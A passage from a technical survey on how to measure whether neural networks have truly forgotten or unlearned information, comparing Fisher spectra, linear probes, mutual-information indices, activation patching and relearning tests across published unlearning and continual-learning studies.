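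The lasting shifts in Xu and colleagues' experiments look more like general damage than erasure, as does the large drift at the same settings. The shifts were similar when the researchers computed the spectra on retained or unrelated text. They did not compute a spectrum from a model retrained without the forget set, which would have provided a baseline.

The recovery of a spectrum also does not prove that a relearned model relies on the same weights as the original. The model could rely on different weights and still have the original spectrum, because a histogram shows how many weights have each Fisher value but not which weights they are.

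Xu and colleagues support their interpretation with the approximation that if unlearning changes a weight by δ, its Fisher value changes by an amount of order |δ|. From this they derive an average Fisher value that falls as the weight changes get larger. But this approximation limits only the size of the change in the Fisher value, which could also rise. In the one-weight model, for example, lowering w from 4.6 to 0 raises the empirical Fisher from 0.0001 to 0.25.

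### Interactions and scale

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix ignores interactions between weights. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂, and every entry of the 2 × 2 Fisher matrix F is 1. If w₁ rises by 1 and w₂ falls by 1, the output stays the same. The full matrix correctly gives ½ δᵀFδ = 0, where δ is the vector of weight changes, but the diagonal alone gives 1. If both weights rise by 1, the full matrix gives 2 and the diagonal still gives 1. When used to measure unlearning, the diagonal could therefore indicate a large change when the output is the same, or miss part of a real change.

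Fisher values also depend on how the network divides a calculation between its layers. In a layer that sets negative values to zero, multiplying all the weights leading into a feature by 10 and dividing all the weights leading out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. But the Fisher values of the incoming weights become 100 times smaller, and those of the outgoing weights 100 times larger. A spectrum for the first layer alone would shift to the left by two orders of magnitude, although the network had forgotten nothing. The efficacy score would also change, because it adds up the values for all the weights.

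The Fisher norm of the change δ, √(δᵀFδ), does not have this problem. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) includes the theorem that the norm stays the same however one parameterises the network. In the example, the same adjustment to an incoming weight is now 10 times larger, and squaring it exactly offsets a Fisher value 100 times smaller. Comparing an original and an unlearned model by the Fisher norm of the difference in their weights would therefore be more reliable than comparing their spectra. But for small changes, half the squared norm is just an estimate of the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which anyone can measure from the outputs.

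## Probes and mutual information: what can still be read from the activations

Information is readable from a layer if a classifier trained on that layer's frozen activations can recover it for new inputs. The usual classifier is a linear probe. Given activations h(x) and labels y, a researcher finds the weights

W* = argmin over W of Σ loss(W h(x), y)

on some of the inputs, without changing the network, and then measures the probe's accuracy on other inputs.

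A probe tests for one chosen piece of information, whereas CKA averages over everything the activations encode. So a probe for the birthplace gets all three cases right in the four-question example, where CKA ranked them the wrong way round.

The two measures also disagree on real networks. Yong and colleagues trained probes on the networks that they had made to forget aeroplanes:

| Model | Forget-set CKA with retrained models | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes |
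|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.580 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0.800 | 45.1% |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 83.4% |
| SSD | 0.603 | 70.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 46.0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 74.7% |

POUR-P came closer to the retrained models in CKA than the other three methods, yet aeroplanes were easiest to read from its features.

Readable information is not necessarily information that the network itself uses. (The logit lens avoids this problem in part by passing a middle layer's activations through the network's own final layer.)

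### What remains of an old task

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) uses probes to distinguish a loss of information from a mismatch between the features and an old task's output head. If training on a new task only reordered the features that enter the old head, that head would fail, but a new one trained on the reordered features would be as accurate as before. The paper therefore defines representation forgetting as the drop in the accuracy of the best linear classifier on the network's features, from just after the network learned the task to some later time.

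They repeated the experiment of Ramasesh and colleagues, in which a network learns one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other. The accuracy of a ResNet on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%. Probes on its successive blocks of layers lost much less:

| Block | Probe before the second task | Probe after it | CKA between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 64.6% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 0.93 |
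| 2 | 71.6% | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | 0.78 |
| 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |

The CKA values come from Ramasesh and colleagues. In block 4, CKA had dropped to 0.31, but the probe lost only about one percentage point.

In a sequence of ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe on the final network still reached 64.8%. With a replay buffer of 20 old images per class, final accuracy on the first task was 61.3% and probe accuracy was 76.0%. Replay therefore raised the network's own accuracy by about 40 points but probe accuracy by only about 11. Davari, Asadi and colleagues concluded that the representations in many standard tests "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information".

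One of their results does not fit this conclusion well. In an online version of the ten-task sequence, where the network was trained on each example only once, it reached 18.6% accuracy on the first task. After nine more tasks, a probe reached 39.8% on that first task. Memory of the task alone can hardly explain an accuracy more than twice as high as the network ever achieved. The later tasks may have improved the features, and the probe itself was trained on data from the first task.

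### Comparing with the level before learning

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, object that a probe can do well on a task before the network has learned it. A new head starts from guessing, but features learned from earlier tasks already help with the next one. They therefore measure what the network loses relative to what it gained. If r(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after the network has learned task i, the relative forgetting of task j after n more tasks is

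[r(j, j) − r(j + n, j)] / [r(j, j) − r(j − 1, j)].

Suppose, as a made-up example, that learning a task raises output accuracy from 20% to 85% and probe accuracy from 70% to 85%. After further tasks, output accuracy falls to 25% and probe accuracy to 72%. Output accuracy has fallen by 60 points and probe accuracy by only 13, but both have lost most of what they gained from learning the task, 60 of 65 points (92%) for the output and 13 of 15 (87%) for the probe.

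Hess and colleagues trained networks on 19 tasks of five classes each from the MiniImageNet photograph dataset. For all but the first few tasks, the features lost nearly everything they had gained from a task, as did the output.

To explain the exceptions, they trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. If the network trained on every task does better on the omitted task, the difference must come from having trained on it. Just after the task, this difference in probe accuracy was between 12 and 23 percentage points. By the end of the sequence, it was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, with standard errors of about the same size. For the first task, it fell from 23.4 points to 0.1. The information that survived from the early tasks seemed to be mostly information that the network also learned from the later ones.

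The network trained without one of the tasks is the closest thing in continual learning to a retrained model. By that standard, most of the task-specific information had been erased, at least as far as a linear probe can detect. Davari, Asadi and colleagues were right that a new head can restore much of the lost accuracy, but this finding undermines their explanation that the network had kept what it learned from the old task.

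Another experiment suggests that the lost features had been useful. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and trained one probe on the features of all the copies together. On a task that none of the copies had seen, this probe did 36.5 points better than a probe on an untrained network, while a probe on the final network alone did 24.9 points better. The combined features are more numerous, but the result held when Hess and colleagues reduced their number.

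Some training methods preserve task-specific information. With "learning without forgetting", which trains the network to keep its old outputs while it learns new data, the network still had an advantage over the one that skipped the task.

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, repeated the relative comparison for the fifth task of a CIFAR-100 sequence. Probe accuracy again fell quickly to its level before that task. They also scored the probe on unusual training images, which a network normally classifies correctly only if it has trained on them. Accuracy on these images followed the same pattern, and probes on networks that had learned only other tasks still classified a substantial share of them correctly. Kozal and colleagues take this as a sign that images memorised in ordinary training are not necessarily memorised in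 a sequence of tasks. A simpler explanation is that the probe itself had memorised some of these images, which were presumably among the task-five images it was trained on.

### "Accessibility collapse" and hidden concepts

In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) return to the view that most forgotten knowledge is still in the network. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each, with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero, but probe accuracy at the last layer fell from 61.6% to 46.8%, which is 76% of its original value. A new head trained on the frozen encoder reached 41.5% on that task, 75.7% of the original accuracy. They conclude that catastrophic forgetting is mainly a failure to access retained knowledge, and that this failure is concentrated in the head.

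The head had failed. An accuracy of exactly zero is worse than guessing among ten classes, which suggests that the final network was choosing among the classes of all ten tasks and always picked one from a newer task. A probe that chooses among only ten classes solves an easier problem, so the difference between 0% and 46.8% exaggerates how much information in the activations the head's accuracy failed to reveal.

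The evidence that the encoder had kept the first task is weaker. Trivedi and Melwani did not compare it with a control network that had never trained on that task, and Hess and colleagues found the most misleading results for the first task. In the first block of layers, probe accuracy rose from 64.5% to 66.7% during the later tasks, which looks like a general improvement in the features. The starting accuracy is also uncertain, because another of their tables gives it as 63.0%. If that figure is right, the new head recovered only 66% of it. They count the survival of saved checkpoints as further support, but a saved copy of the old weights keeps its accuracy whatever happens to the network afterwards.

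Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, examine smaller units than whole tasks. Just after a network learns a task, they train a sparse autoencoder on its activations. This is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features respond to a recognisable pattern, such as penguins or brown furry objects, and Filus and colleagues use them as stand-ins for concepts. After the network has learned more tasks, they proceed in three steps:

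1. They run the old task's images through the changed network and check which concepts are still active.
2. They fit a linear map, Wh + b, that brings the new activations as close as possible to the old ones on training images. They apply it to test images and check which missing concepts return.
3. For the concepts missing from the new activations, they train a classifier to predict from those activations whether the concept was originally present in an image.

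In a two-task CIFAR-10 sequence with ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell from 93.3% to 66.9%. Many of the first task's concepts became inactive, but the linear map restored a large fraction of them. It also restored most of the accuracy of a probe trained on the old activations. A small nonlinear map did no better overall. When the network was trained with Learning without Forgetting, accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 90.8%, and the linear map restored nearly everything. Under ordinary training, recovery became less complete as more tasks followed, which suggests that some information was really lost.

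Filus and colleagues report that no concept was lost entirely, but they use an extremely strict criterion, counting a concept as lost only if the classifier in the last step has an F1 score of zero. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found, so it is zero only if the classifier never correctly identifies a case. Even random guessing can meet this standard for retention. If a concept occurs in 5% of images, tossing a coin for each image gives an F1 of about 0.09. One of the surviving concepts had an F1 of 0.28. The study also has no comparison with a network that never learned the old task, and a linear map might restore some of the concepts from such a network too.

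### How a change to the head can hide a class

A model retrained without the forgotten data is a natural control for unlearning. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used this control to test several methods on image classifiers. They tracked random labelling step by step as they used it to remove the aeroplane class from a CIFAR-10 network. Output accuracy on aeroplanes fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, but the accuracy of a linear probe hardly changed throughout.

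They explain this with neural collapse, a pattern that appears in the last layer when a classifier trains until its training error is close to zero. It has four parts:

- The features of all training images in a class shrink towards the class average.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, spread out as far from one another as possible, at equal angles. With three classes, they point 120 degrees apart.
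- The head's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's average.
- The head therefore assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

Suppose that the features stay fixed and only the head changes. Gao and colleagues prove that gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set then leads to these weights:

w_f = −(1 − γ)μ_f for the forgotten class, and w_i ∝ αμ_i + βμ_f for every other class i,

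where μ is a class average and α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's weights now point directly away from its own images.

A three-class example with made-up values shows the effect. Let the class averages have length 1, let the dot product of any two be −0.5, and take w_f = −0.5μ_f and w_i = 0.8μ_i + 0.2μ_f. An image of the forgotten class, with features μ_f, scores −0.5 for its own class and −0.2 for each of the others, so the network misclassifies it. An image of a retained class, with features μ_i, scores 0.7 for its own class, 0.25 for the forgotten class and −0.5 for the other retained class, so the network classifies it correctly. Forget accuracy is therefore 0% and retain accuracy 100%, although the features have not changed.

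The proof assumes fixed features, so it shows that changing the head is enough, but not that unlearning methods change only the head. Gao and colleagues therefore measured the angle between weights and averages after standard unlearning. The two stayed aligned for the retained classes but not for the forgotten one. They also ran the methods with the encoder frozen. On CIFAR-10, random labelling with a frozen encoder gave 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the others, compared with 0% and 92.9% when all the weights could change. This agrees with the head-distillation experiment and with Kim and colleagues' results from updating only the last layer.

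In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) show that a class is easiest to suppress in the last layers but can also be suppressed in earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient of the forget-set loss was in the late layers. They could recover the same amount whether they restricted the updates to SALUN's selected weights, restricted them to random weights, or left them unrestricted. They then froze the last block and the head, so that unlearning had to change earlier layers. Unlearning could still suppress the class in the output, and a linear probe could still separate it.

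### How much a retrained model reveals

Probe accuracy means little until one knows what the same probe achieves on a retrained model. Gao and colleagues trained their probes on all the classes, including the forgotten one. They also used a simpler classifier, which averages the features of each class and assigns every image to the nearest average. For one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class was:

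| Model | Own output | Linear probe | Nearest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| SALUN | 0.0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| Random labelling | 0.0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| UNSIR | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |

Only about 15 points of the 92.5% for random labelling are evidence of residual information, because a network that has never seen the class reaches 77.4%. For the last two methods, the conclusion depends on the classifier. The linear probe scores lower on their activations than on the retrained model's, while the nearest-average classifier scores higher.

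When Gao and colleagues removed a single CIFAR-100 class, the probe reached 75.0% on the original model and 85.2% on the retrained one, so it could not detect what unlearning leaves behind. Habbati and colleagues had a similar problem with a classifier based on class prototypes. On CIFAR-10, it recovered about 52 points more from the unlearned models than from retrained ones, but on CIFAR-100 the results were close because retraining barely reduced what could be recovered.

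As in the ImageNet experiments of Kim and colleagues, the network probably learns most of the features needed for the missing class from the remaining ones. When more classes are removed at once, probe accuracy is again clearly lower on the retrained model. With ten CIFAR-100 classes removed, it was 75.9% on the original model, 60.9% on the retrained model and 72.1% after random labelling. With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes removed, the accuracies were 66.1%, 30.4% and 57.8%.

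*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) reports probe accuracy relative to a retrained model, on the grounds that visual features encode class structure anyway. Gao and colleagues instead treat lower probe accuracy as better, even when it falls below the retrained model's. This criterion, like the absolute standard of Jang and colleagues, suits removing a capability better than removing particular data.

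### The information difference index

A probe on the last layer can miss information that an earlier layer still holds. The information difference index of Jeon and colleagues covers the whole encoder and compares the model with a retrained one. Let Y be 1 for an input from the forget set and 0 for one from the retain set, and let Z_ℓ be the activations of layer ℓ. The mutual information I(Z_ℓ; Y) is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about Y. If half the inputs come from each set and the activations distinguish them perfectly, the mutual information is one bit, or 0.69 nats.

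Nobody can compute this quantity directly for thousands of features, so Jeon and colleagues estimate it with a formula called InfoNCE. For a batch of K inputs with activations z and labels y, the estimate is

(1/K) Σₖ log [ exp(f(zₖ) · g(yₖ)) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp(f(zₖ) · g(yⱼ))) ].

The functions f and g turn activations and labels into vectors, and training adjusts both to maximize the estimate. For each input, the fraction is the score of the correct label divided by the average score of all the labels in the batch. If f and g don't separate the two sets at all, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If they separate two equally common labels perfectly, the correct label scores twice the average, and the logarithm is log 2, or 0.69.

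For each layer, f has the same architecture as the network above that layer, with new random weights and one extra linear layer. g is one trainable vector per label. In effect, the estimate comes from a nonlinear probe, which is deeper for early layers, where information is harder to extract.

Plotting the estimates by layer gives one curve for each model. The index adds up the differences from the retrained model's curve and divides by the same sum for the original:

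IDI = Σ_ℓ [I_u(ℓ) − I_r(ℓ)] / Σ_ℓ [I_o(ℓ) − I_r(ℓ)],

where u, r and o stand for the unlearned, retrained and original models. Suppose the estimates at three layers are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60 for the original, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30 for the retrained model, and 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40 for the unlearned one. The index is (0 + 0.05 + 0.10) / (0 + 0.10 + 0.30), or about 0.38.

An index of 1 means that the encoder holds as much of this information as the original did. Head distillation, for example, scores exactly 1. An index of 0 means that the total matches the retrained model's. A negative value means that the unlearned model holds less than the retrained one, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning. They removed one class from CIFAR-10 and, in a second experiment, five classes from ImageNet:

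| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Bad-T | 1.014 | 1.152 |
| SALUN | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labelling | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | −0.051 |

On CIFAR-10, SALUN left 94% of the original model's excess information and gradient ascent left a third, although both had reduced forget accuracy to zero. The index is also stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.004 for Bad-T, whose membership-inference results varied widely between runs.

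The results don't carry over from one dataset to another. SCRUB appears to succeed on CIFAR-10, where its features also passed the linear probe of Yong and colleagues, but on ImageNet it kept about half of the excess. A negative value is also ambiguous. EU-10, which retrains the last ten layers from scratch, had a test accuracy of 93.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.6% for the retrained model, so its negative value may only reflect somewhat worse features.

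Because the index is a sum, a surplus in one layer can cancel a deficit in another. An unlearned model with 0.1 nats too much mutual information in one layer and 0.1 too little in the next would score 0 without matching the retrained model in either. The separate curves, which Jeon and colleagues also plot, would show the mismatch. The index is also unreliable when the original model's curve is close to the retrained model's, because its denominator is then nearly zero.

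Despite its name, the index depends on how hard the information is to extract. If every input gets slightly different activations, the exact mutual information is the same in all three models, and an index computed from it would be zero divided by zero. The index works because f, with its limited size and training data, can extract the information more easily from some networks than from others.

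When no retrained model is available, Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference. The index can then rank methods, but a score of zero no longer means that the forget set's influence is gone.

### When the probe does the learning

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from those examples rather than from the network's activations. When Jeon and colleagues trained new heads on only 2% of CIFAR-10, random labelling left the forgotten class more than 40 points easier to recover than retraining did. When Gao and colleagues trained their probes on all the data, the gap was 15 points. The networks and forgotten classes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that extra training data help a probe most when the network retains least about the class, and that a probe trained on little data therefore separates unlearned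 from retrained networks more clearly.

Probe accuracy is even weaker evidence that a model has retained information when the probe tests a single fact. Suppose someone trains a probe on ten questions about Teodora Vance's birthplace, all labelled "Valparaíso", along with questions about other authors, and tests it on ten rewordings. The probe can succeed by detecting her name, because the labels supply the birthplace. A model retrained without her biography also distinguishes her name from others, so a probe trained on its activations could score 100% too.

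A better design trains the probe on authors in the retain set and tests it on those in the forget set. The probe then succeeds only if the network represents a forgotten author from Valparaíso in the same way as a remembered one. Another precaution is to assign each author a random city and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If this second probe also does well on reworded questions about the same authors, it is memorising names.

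Probing also requires examples of what the network was supposed to forget. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) points out that its own linear probe depends on real labelled images. After a deletion request, the person checking the result may no longer be allowed to keep the data.

### When a probe fails

A failed probe shows only that one classifier, with its particular training data, did not recover the information from one layer. Suppose that two features, each either 1 or −1, are equal for authors born in Valparaíso and opposite for authors born in Lisbon. If all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone predicts the birthplace, and no linear classifier can separate the two cities. But the product of the features is always 1 for Valparaíso and −1 for Lisbon, and a small nonlinear network could learn to compute it.

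The choice of layer also matters. In Trivedi and Melwani's experiment, a probe on the last block reached 46.8% and one on the block before it reached 60.3%. Testing only the last block would have underestimated how much information was still available in the network.

More powerful probes on more layers are less likely to miss information that remains in the activations, but they also learn more from their own training labels, which raises the retrained model's score too. The most convincing positive result is therefore one where the unlearned model scores clearly higher than retrained models with a simple probe trained on few labels, as with random labelling on CIFAR-10. A negative result is more convincing when powerful probes find no such advantage in any layer, though the information could still be encoded in a way that nobody has tried to read.

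## Patching, restoration and relearning: what the network can still use

A probe can find Teodora Vance's birthplace in a layer's activations even if no later part of the network can turn it into an answer. Researchers test what a network can still use by changing one part of the computation and rerunning it with the rest unchanged. Suppose an unlearned model no longer answers "Valparaíso", but does so again when its head is replaced with the original model's. The unlearned encoder must then still supply the information that head uses to produce the answer. Measuring the activations could not have shown this, because it doesn't reveal which differences affect the output.

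Interventions carry a risk that measurements don't: they can put the missing information back. It therefore matters where a recovered answer came from.

### The logit lens

A language model normally applies its output head only to the last layer's activations. The logit lens applies the same head to a middle layer's activations, which gives a probability for every possible next token. If "Valparaíso" has a high probability at that layer, the activations hold the answer in a form that the head can decode. The lens involves no training, so unlike a probe, it cannot learn the answer from labelled examples.

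But the lens skips all the layers in between, and the head scores each token along one fixed direction. Suppose the direction for "Valparaíso" is (1, 0) and a layer's activations are (5, 0), which gives a score of 5. If unlearning rotates the activations by 90 degrees to (0, 5), the score drops to 0. The rotation loses no information, and a later layer could reverse it, but the answer would look erased through the lens. Lee and colleagues attribute some false signs of erasure to such shifts.

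### The unlearning depth score

Lee and colleagues therefore let the original model's later layers process the activations before its head reads them. Their unlearning depth score relies on activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. They give each model a forget-set question together with the correct answer, and score only the tokens that carry the fact, such as "historical fiction" after "predominantly writes in the genre of". The procedure has two stages, which they repeat for every layer:

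1. They copy the retrained model's activations, at the positions that predict those tokens, into the original model and let the original finish the computation. The resulting drop in the tokens' average log probability is Δ₁. It measures how much the original knows at that layer that the retrained model doesn't.
2. They do the same with the unlearned model's activations. This drop is Δ₂.

The layer erasure ratio is Δ₂/Δ₁, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. At 0, the unlearned model's activations serve the original as well as its own do. At 1, they are no more use to it than the retrained model's. Layers where Δ₁ is 0.05 or less are left out as noise, and the others count in proportion to Δ₁:

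depth score = Σ Δ₁ · ratio / Σ Δ₁.

The score for a model is the average over all questions, from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased to the level of the retrained model).

As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models that had trained on only part of the forget set. For a Llama model with one billion weights, the score was 0.153 when training left out 10% of the forget set and 0.496 when it left out half. With eight billion weights, the scores were 0.101 and 0.455. The score therefore rises roughly in line with the share of facts left out of training.

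Their published example uses a model that had learned to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. The fact is an invented author's genre, historical fiction. These are the values for every second layer:

| Layer | Patching Δ₁ | Patching Δ₂ | Patching ratio | Lens ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | left out | – | – | 0.667 |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1.000 |
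| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, patching in the retrained model's activations divides the typical token's probability by about 3.7 (e^1.299), while patching in the unlearned model's divides it by only 1.35. For the patched layers in the table, the weighted sum is 0.862 and the weights add up to 4.249, so the score is 0.203. The published score, which includes the layers in between, is 0.209. The logit lens, scored the same way, gives 0.801. Patching and the logit lens agree at layer 15 because it is the last layer, followed only by the head.

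The fact appears mostly erased when measured with the lens but mostly intact when measured with patching. Patching is the better evidence here because the original model could still produce the answer from the unlearned model's activations. The original model may get part of the answer from its own activations for earlier words, which the patch doesn't replace. But it can also do this when the patched activations come from the retrained model, so the first stage accounts for this effect.

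A high depth score is weaker evidence of erasure than a low score is of suppression. If unlearning scrambles the activations so that the original network's later layers can't undo the change, the answer disappears and the score approaches 1, even if a network with suitably adjusted layers could still use those activations. RMU, which pushes activations in a random direction, might cause this. The score did best in Lee and colleagues' own comparison of 20 metrics, but they also acknowledge that capping the ratio at 1 makes excessive changes look like perfect unlearning.

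### Yes-or-no questions and missing reference models

The depth of unlearning can vary within a single model. Lee and colleagues sorted the questions for a model that had been fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" to everything in the forget set:

| Type of answer | Questions | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Person's name | 15 | 0.025 |
| Book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
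| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |

They suggest that "I don't know" negates a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers, but does not negate a name or a title. The test's format offers a simpler explanation. When the answer is "Yes", that is its first word, which is where the model learned to begin "I don't know". For a name, the test supplies an opening such as "The author's full name is", which takes the model past that point. The low scores would then show that the model can still complete the answer when given its opening, although it no longer produces that opening itself.

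The second stage can run alone when no retrained model is available. Lee and colleagues ranked 150 unlearned models by Δ₂ averaged over all layers and questions, and the ranking was almost the same as the full score's (a rank correlation of 0.994). The average is therefore enough to choose between methods or settings, but it does not show whether any model has reached erasure, because Δ₂ has no fixed upper reference point. All 150 models came from one original model and one benchmark, TOFU, so the agreement may be weaker elsewhere.

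The score can also change which settings look best. When Lee and colleagues added it to the behavioural metrics, the preferred learning rate for NPO rose from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the depth score of the chosen model rose by 0.199.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

Jang and colleagues patch in the opposite direction, putting some of the original model's features into the unlearned model and checking whether it recognises the forgotten class again. Their method therefore mainly tests the unlearned model's later layers, whereas the depth score evaluates the earlier ones.

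They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. To find the features that belong to a class, they used a sparse autoencoder that allows only K features to be active at once. After discarding features that were always or never active, they ranked the rest by how well each one detected the class, measured by F1 score, and kept the top 5K/4 (20 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNette). Removing these features from the original model lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by at most about half a point.

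For each chosen feature, with value o in the original and u in the unlearned model, the restored value is

u + α(o − u), with α = 10.

If α were 1, this would simply reinstate the original value. With α = 10, a feature that was 2 in the original and 0.5 after unlearning becomes 15.5. These are the accuracies on the forgotten class before and after restoration at layer 10:

| Method | Birds (CIFAR-10), before | Birds, after | Petrol pumps (ImageNette), before | Petrol pumps, after |
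|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Random labelling | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% |
| SALUN | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| CF-K | 12.2% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| EU-K | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the 12 methods only suppress the class. They consider EU-K, which resets some layers, effective at deleting it, and note that Bad-T, CF-K and SSD also allow much less restoration than the other methods.

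This division is doubtful because the retrained model, which started from the pretrained checkpoint, also recovers almost completely. Recovery after random labelling or SALUN is therefore no evidence of residual information. Restoration at an earlier layer separates the models better. For petrol pumps at layer 8, it brought the retrained model to 43.4%, and L1-Sparse was the only unlearning method to exceed that, at 84.7%.

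The restored features also come from the original model's response to the same image, so the intervention supplies the information that a bird is present. A successful restoration shows that the later layers still respond to bird features, especially when those features are strongly amplified, but not that the unlearned encoder still computes them.

The test can also wrongly pass a method as deletion when every feature is intact. This happens when unlearning leaves the encoder untouched, as head distillation does. Then o = u for every feature, so the formula changes nothing and the forgotten class stays at zero. The same would happen with EU-K at any layer below the ones it resets. Bad-T also gives reason for caution, since Jeon and colleagues found that its encoder held as much information about a forgotten class as the original model's did.

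### When a suppressed score stays useful

Samanta and colleagues could run a cleaner test in their toy networks, because they knew exactly what each input feature contributed. In 100 of these networks, two features, A and B, share a direction in the hidden layer but have opposite signs. The network computes its output for B by adding a bias to a score and setting negative totals to zero.

Suppose B alone gives a score of 0.5 and A alone gives −0.5. If suppression lowers the bias to −2, the totals are −1.5 and −2.5, and the output is zero for both. Setting the bias back to 0 gives outputs of 0.5 and 0, which separate the two inputs again. This works because the scores kept their order below the threshold. Changing the bias can't correct that order if it is wrong.

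Restoring the bias in these 100 networks, with the encoder fixed, partly recovered their ability to detect B. The probability of ranking an input with B above one without it rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the negative total with its absolute value. In the example, the output becomes 1.5 for B and 2.5 for A, so it rises for both, but more for A, the wrong one. In the experiment, the ranking probability was 0.159, far worse than guessing. Someone who tested only inputs containing B would have mistaken this for recovery. The restoration results of Jang and colleagues cover only images of the forgotten class, so they lack a control using other images.

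Whether the bias matters depends on the network's design. With a smoother output function, suppression shrank the typical output from 0.136 to 0.007 but barely changed the ranking, so the tiny outputs still carried the information. With an extra layer that was free to change, restoring the bias brought the ranking score to only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression.

The representation itself weakens when the encoder can change. To find out why, Samanta and colleagues took 30 suppressed networks, unfroze their encoders and trained each one in three different ways:

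| Further training | Length of B's vector in the hidden layer | Linear probe for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| Only the other 15 outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| The same, but with B absent from the inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| Only B's own output | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training the other outputs nearly eliminated B's vector, while the training aimed at B's own output did little. In this network, B is statistically independent of the other features, so its contribution to the hidden layer only adds noise to their outputs. Under simplifying assumptions, that noise raises their loss by

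(σ²/n) · vᵀHv,

where v is B's vector, σ² the variance of B, n the number of features, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Shrinking v lowers the loss, except along directions that the other outputs ignore.

This suggests that training on retained material can weaken a forgotten feature, but only where the feature interferes with learning that material. If B helped to predict the other features, the same training could preserve part of it. Even here B was not erased, since a probe made of decision trees still scored 0.718, compared with 0.931 before suppression, although its score fell to 0.506 when a little noise was added to the activations.

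### Relearning and the retrained control

Patching and restoration test only the routes through the network that a researcher chose in advance. Relearning lets the whole network adjust, so it can expose information that no single patch would have reached. The main confound in relearning is that fine-tuning on the forget set may teach the network the material again.

One control is to fine-tune a retrained model in the same way. If accuracy rises from zero to 80% in the unlearned model and to 55% in the retrained one, only the 25-point difference suggests residual information.

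Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, ran a controlled test of this kind on a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a classifier give an attacker's chosen answer. They edited one layer of a ResNet-18 using only 10% of the poisoned training images, and the attack's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%. After an edit of the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images brought the attack back, while a model that had never been poisoned stayed near zero, so the eight images had evidently not taught the trigger from nothing. The clean model is the right control because a model retrained without the known 10% still learns the trigger from the other 90%.

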